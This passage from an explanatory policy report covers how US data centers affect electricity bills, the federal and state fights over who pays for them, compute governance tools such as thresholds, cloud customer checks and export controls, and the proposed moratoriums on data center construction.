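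The strongest evidence against the headline comes from PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states and Washington, D.C. PJM holds auctions that pay power plants to be available when demand peaks. The price rose from about $29 to $270 per megawatt per day between two successive auctions. E3 estimated each cause's contribution by adding the causes to a model in every possible order and averaging the results. Growth in demand, mostly from data centers, accounted for $121 of the $241 increase. Peak demand had grown by only about 2%, but supply was so tight that this raised the price for everyone. If a utility passed on the whole increase, a household that accounts for 2 kilowatts of peak demand would pay about $14 more a month, half of it because of growth in demand.

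Bloomberg's *Data Centers Added $6.5 Billion to Big US Grid’s Power Cost* (2026) attributes 49% of the $47.2 billion in costs across three auctions, or about $23 billion, to data centers. A data center in PJM can help raise the auction price even if it pays the same price as everyone else. The Coalition's claim about full cost is reasonable for existing rates in Virginia, but it does not rule out an effect on other people's bills.

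### The fight over federal rules

On March 4, 2026, the White House announced the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, under which companies promise to cover the energy and infrastructure costs of their data centers. A proposed Senate resolution, reproduced by Congress.wiki (2026), describes a duty to pay for power whether or not a company uses it. Read literally, that duty would require the company that reserved 100 megawatts to pay the full $1 million a month, which is stricter than either Ohio's tariff or the Coalition's terms. But the pledge is voluntary, so customers' protection depends on the contracts and rates that follow.

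Congress then took up H.R. 9340, the Ratepayer Protection Act. The original bill asked states to consider making any project of at least 100 megawatts pay for the new plants and grid upgrades it needed. Under that rule, the data centers in the example above would pay the full $30 million. *Data center lobby grumbles about reworked Ratepayer Protection Act* (Davidson, 2026) reports that the Coalition, Microsoft and Google supported this version. This suggests that the Coalition could accept a demanding definition of cost if it also applied to other industries.

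In July, the House Energy and Commerce Committee narrowed the bill to data centers and approved it 52 to 0. Levi objected that this left "everyday Americans vulnerable to the costs associated with large load growth" from other industries. The American Iron and Steel Institute, whose members no longer faced the charges, welcomed the change. Microsoft and Google did not publicly withdraw their support.

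The House passed the narrower bill 417 to 3 in September. Its direct effect would be limited because states would have to consider the standard but could reject it, according to Roll Call's *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House* (2026). *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* (Howland, 2026) reports that analysts at ClearView Energy Partners thought the bill would largely reinforce what states were already doing. The bill then stalled in the Senate, where Mike Lee, the Republican chair of the energy committee, had shown little interest in it.

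Federal regulators may have more influence than the bill. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate transmission and wholesale power markets, issued "show cause" orders to six regional grid operators. Roll Call reports that FERC told them to propose changes to how large electricity users connect to the grid. State tariffs alone can't determine who pays, because some connection costs enter regional transmission charges that FERC oversees and then reach households through state rates. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, found 130 data center connection projects in seven PJM states in 2024 whose costs were passed on this way, totaling about $4.4 billion. Utilities had described only six of them as having no cost to other customers.

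Beer and colleagues caution that special contracts may have covered some of that money, but accept the group's broader point that utilities can profit from building lines whose costs they spread across all customers. In 2025, the Data Center Coalition asked the Energy Department for more transparency in transmission planning, which would make these costs easier to trace. The coalition said in *IRP Stakeholder Workshop #3* (2026), a filing to Illinois officials, that it had taken part in utility proceedings in more than a dozen states. It is therefore well placed to influence how states carry out any new federal rules.

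The November elections have improved the chances of a stronger bill. Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). H.R. 9340 will expire with the current Congress unless the Senate passes it. Martin Heinrich, the senior Democrat on the Senate energy committee, has said the bill does nothing meaningful about rising costs, and has proposed requiring large customers to finance the grid infrastructure they need. Frank Pallone, his counterpart on the House committee, supports H.R. 9340 but has also backed a national moratorium. President Trump would still have to sign any new law, though his pledge makes it harder for him to oppose the principle that data centers should pay.

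## Data centers as a point of control over AI

The Coalition wants companies to build data centers faster. Many researchers who study the risks of AI see them as a place to monitor AI or slow it down. Their approach, called compute governance, uses rules on chips, data centers or cloud services to observe, direct or limit AI development. Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues set out the standard case for it in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

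A developer needs data, algorithms and compute to train a model. Sastry and colleagues argued that compute is the easiest of these to govern. It is detectable, because a large training run needs thousands of chips and a power supply that is hard to hide. It is excludable, because a seller can refuse to deliver a chip, whereas anyone who obtains an algorithm can copy it. It is countable, in chips or operations. Finally, very few companies can make the best chips. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest circuits. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, estimates that even a technologically advanced country would probably need more than a decade to replicate this supply chain.

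Because compute can be counted, lawmakers can set a compute threshold, a number of training operations above which a rule applies. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk." President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers to report models above 10²⁶, and California's 2025 law on frontier models uses the same figure. The hypothetical trillion-parameter model, at 6 × 10²⁵, would exceed the European threshold but not the American ones. A 20-megawatt site running GB200 chips at 40% utilization would take about 116 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, and a one-gigawatt site a little over two days.

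### The limits of counting compute

Thresholds go out of date because developers keep getting the same performance from less compute. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. At that pace, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations two years later with an eighth of the compute. But *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the gain came from changes that help mainly at large scale. Small developers may therefore catch up more slowly than the average suggests, which would make compute a more durable point of control.

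Developers who spread a training run over several sites can also avoid some thresholds. Biden's order required companies to report any computing cluster rated above 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 80 megawatts of GB200 chips, but it counted only machines in a single data center. A company could have put 50 megawatts in each of two buildings and reported neither. It would still have had to report the model if the whole training run used more than 10²⁶ operations.

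A threshold on training also misses the compute that developers use afterwards, for instance when they let a model reason for longer about a hard problem. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) therefore lists restrictions on inference (running finished models) among the powers that governments may need. It adds that governments may also have to restrict progress in algorithms. Those restrictions would be much harder to enforce, because there is no factory or power line to inspect.

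### Checks on cloud customers

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule for cloud companies. It would have required them to verify the identity of foreign customers and tell the government when one trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal addressed a gap in export controls, since a developer that cannot buy chips can often rent them.

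Eleven trade associations objected in a letter published by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024). They argued that criminals would give false names, that collecting personal data would undermine trust among customers abroad, and that cloud providers do not readily know how their customers train models. They wanted the department to consider the AI reporting duty separately and to emphasize a program that encourages providers to detect and deter abuse.

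The argument about false names is strong for a hacker who rents one server for an afternoon but weaker for frontier training. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 28 million chip-hours on GB200s, which would cost $83 million at an illustrative $3 per chip-hour. A provider will usually want to know who is paying that much, although a shell company could still hide the real customer.

The associations had a stronger argument about providers' limited knowledge. A colocation operator knows even less than a cloud company, because it may never touch its tenants' machines. A better rule might require the developer to report the training run and the provider to confirm how many chips it rented out and for how long.

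The Biden administration never finished the rule. President Trump revoked the 2023 order that the AI reporting duty was based on during his first day back in office. The customer checks were based on a separate order, which Trump had signed in January 2021.

### Limits on who gets chips

Export controls determine who can buy advanced chips. In December 2024, five associations wrote to the White House about a planned rule that would cap sales of these chips to each country. In their letter, SIIA's *Proposed Export Controls on Advanced AI Chips and Compute Framework* (2024), they warned that caps would push countries toward Chinese suppliers. They also said that exporters could not follow the caps without data on their competitors' sales. An agency that licenses each sale can track total sales to each country itself, but the associations doubted that the Commerce Department had the resources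 to do this.

The department published the rule, known as the AI diffusion rule, in January 2025. It exempted 18 close allies and partners from the caps and kept advanced chips from China. Most other countries got a basic allowance equivalent to about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips through 2027, enough for the hypothetical trillion-parameter model's five-week training run. The basic cap would therefore mainly have limited how many such models a country could train at once.

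Under the rule, US cloud companies that wanted a general authorization to build abroad would also have had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States. Construction delays in Virginia or Ohio could therefore have held back foreign projects as well. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. Older restrictions on sales to China remained, though the administration later loosened them for some chips.

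The Data Center Coalition signed neither letter. That is weak evidence of its views, since an association can comment separately or leave a subject to another group that its members also fund. Amazon and Google, for example, belong to CCIA, but this shared membership does not mean that the Coalition endorses the letters' arguments.

The Coalition's members also have different stakes in laws on frontier models. California's law applies to developers, so Google must comply, while a landlord such as Digital Realty has much less at risk.

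### Secrecy about energy use

To govern compute, regulators need to know where it is and roughly what it is used for. The Data Center Coalition has defended keeping sites' energy data confidential, arguing that a site's energy use can reveal what work it does. Developers also often ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements, which can keep residents from learning a company's name or a project's expected demand until late in the process.

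The Coalition's reasoning is sound, but the same reasoning explains why a regulator would want the data. A large training run tends to draw power near the site's maximum for weeks, with sudden dips when the chips pause together. The power used to serve users rises and falls with the time of day. Hourly readings could help a regulator distinguish training from serving users.

Even a quarterly total of a site's electricity use can rule out a large training run. GB200 chips need at least 22 gigawatt-hours to perform 10²⁶ operations in 16-bit arithmetic, even at their full rated speed. A site with those chips that used only 10 gigawatt-hours in a quarter could not have completed such a run in that time. A high total proves much less, because serving users also takes power.

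Confidentiality and oversight conflict less if companies report to a regulator instead of the public. The regulator could collect hourly readings and keep them secret, as tax authorities do with company accounts. That would protect trade secrets, but it would not help residents who want to know how much power a nearby site uses, and outside researchers could not check the regulator's conclusions.

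### The federal bill to halt construction

In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York proposed halting construction of AI data centers nationwide. Their announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, called this "a reasonable pause to the development of AI". Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June with nine cosponsors, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Daly (2026), in *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, reported that most lawmakers of both parties had rejected the idea.

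Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* covers any site that companies use to develop or run AI models "at scale", a term it does not define. It also covers sites above 20 megawatts that either can deliver at least 20 kilowatts per server rack or use liquid cooling. A developer that divided a training run among small buildings would avoid the 20-megawatt test but might still be covered by the "at scale" provision.

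The halt would begin as soon as the bill became law and would stop both new and unfinished projects. The bill would also ban upgrades, which would probably prevent companies from increasing an existing site's compute by installing newer chips. Data centers already in operation could keep running.

The bill sets no end date. Construction could resume only after Congress passed one or more laws that expressly ended the moratorium and ensured that:

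- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release, to check that they are safe and effective;
- workers share in the economic gains from AI, with policies to prevent job displacement;
- new data centers do not raise consumers' electricity bills or harm the environment, receive no subsidies, create union jobs, and need the approval of affected communities.

Probably no law could ensure all of this, particularly that AI displaces no jobs. A later Congress could still repeal the moratorium without meeting the conditions. The safety condition applies to products before release, so it would not cover a dangerous model that a company trains and uses only internally, for example to speed up its own AI research.

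The bill would ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centers to any country without comparable laws, to discourage companies from building overseas. Few if any countries would qualify at first, so the ban would cover allies such as Britain and Japan and would be far stricter than the diffusion rule. The ban would not stop China from making its own chips or foreign companies from using chips they already had.

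Cy McNeill, the Data Center Coalition's senior director of federal affairs, said that a moratorium "risks rationing access to digital services" and would hurt the country's competitiveness, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Sanders pitches bill to block data centers* (2026). The concern about digital services is partly justified, because the 20-megawatt threshold could cover cloud sites that do no AI work. In the quoted remarks, McNeill did not address the sponsors' argument that AI is moving too fast for Congress to make it safe.

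### New York's moratorium

New York's moratorium is much narrower. On July 14, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul ordered the state's environmental agency to stop work on most incomplete permit applications for data centers of 50 megawatts or more. Meanwhile, another department is studying how these data centers affect energy, water, air and noise. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026), the order does not affect local permits and exempts sites whose main purpose is manufacturing, research, education or medical care. The research exemption could be disputed if an AI developer claims it for a training site.

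Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) notes that the order is "not a blanket" ban. The governor's office said the pause would last up to a year, but the order itself sets no such limit, according to Jones Day's *New York Enacts First Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026). The pause lasts until the department submits its final environmental study and findings, according to Greenberg Traurig's *New York Executive Order Pauses Discretionary Data Center Permitting Pending Environmental Review*.

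State legislators want to go further and have passed a one-year moratorium on data centers above 20 megawatts. The New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* presents it as a way to study the environmental and economic effects. The bill had not yet reached Hochul in early December, according to Dalban (2026) in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*.

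In May, the Coalition had joined business groups and power producers in opposing an earlier moratorium bill. Their joint statement, Capital Region Chamber's *Memo in Opposition to S9144 A10141* (2026), acknowledged that data centers pose "energy and environmental challenges" but called a halt unnecessary and damaging to the state's economy. After Hochul signed her order, Dan Diorio of the Coalition said the order would ensure that investments and jobs "flow elsewhere", according to an Associated Press report in Newsday.

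If Diorio is right, the order will do little to slow AI, because developers will install the same chips in another state. McNeill's warning about rationing implies that a national halt would reduce the total supply of computing. Both claims are plausible, and together they suggest that people who want to slow AI have much more to gain from a federal moratorium than from New York's.

### Whether a halt would make AI safer

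People who worry about AI risk disagree about whether to halt data center construction. Supporters of a halt argue that developers have made models more capable partly by using several times more compute each year, and that they cannot continue for long without new sites. They say a halt would give governments time to write rules and researchers time to learn how to control the models. They add that it would be relatively easy to verify, because a large building site is visible from the air.

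The main weakness is that existing chips would keep running. A company that uses a quarter of its compute for training could quadruple its training compute by dropping everything else, though it would lose the revenue from its users. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, better algorithms could also let a fixed stock of chips do the work of 2.8 times as many after a year. The findings of Gundlach and colleagues suggest a smaller gain, since the company would no longer be scaling up.

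Companies could also stockpile chips during a halt if factories kept producing them, then install several years' worth soon after it ended. AI might then advance more suddenly than it would have with steady construction. The federal bill makes this less likely because its export ban would leave chipmakers with few buyers and a reason to cut production.

In *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, Krueger (2026) argues that a moratorium on data centers is not enough and that governments should target the chips. Krueger is an AI researcher at the University of Montreal and founded Evitable, a nonprofit that warns about AI risk. He and a team of 26 researchers propose a "hardwired" pause, in which manufacturers would stop making chips that can train models and instead make chips that can only run approved models. Governments would also replace existing chips, so companies could keep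 using today's AI but not train its successors.

This plan covers existing chips, which a construction halt would not affect. Krueger says governments could locate and control more than 99.9% of them. The remainder could still matter. If the world had the equivalent of 20 million H100s, 0.1% would be 20,000 chips, enough for a 10²⁶-operation training run in about five months if one group collected them all. A one-gigawatt site could support a far larger run, but better algorithms would make the smaller one more dangerous over time.

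Krueger also says the plan does not require trusting China, but it would still require China either to cooperate or to remain unable to make enough training chips of its own. Someone would also have to decide which models to approve, and governments could abuse that power. Sastry and colleagues had warned that compute governance could concentrate power and threaten privacy.

Krueger reads the November elections as a demand for a pause on AI itself. He notes that 40 of 41 ballot measures on data centers went against the industry, and that Governor Abbott of Texas lost to Gina Hinojosa, who had campaigned for an immediate moratorium. But voters may also oppose data centers because of higher utility bills or noise, so these results are weak evidence of their views on AI. Sanders has since taken a more direct approach, introducing a separate bill with Representative Greg Casar in September to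 ban superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.

Others would rather regulate AI companies than stop data center construction. Turner Lee and West, in *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, published by the Brookings Institution, stress the need to hold the companies accountable. *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026), published in the socialist magazine Jacobin, similarly calls blocking data centers a "tempting shortcut" and says the harder task is to build democratic oversight of how AI develops.

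This criticism applies better to New York's order, which can expire without any new rule on AI models, than to the Sanders bill, which makes such rules a condition of resuming construction. But a Congress willing to pass the Sanders moratorium would probably also have the votes to require safety reviews directly. Those reviews would have the advantage of covering models trained in existing data centers.

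The moratorium may be more useful as a threat. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Public First Action, a group that favors AI safeguards, told the Washington Post that the White House was taking a risk by betting on such limited regulation. If the White House fails to get it, he said, "plan B is Bernie at the moment."
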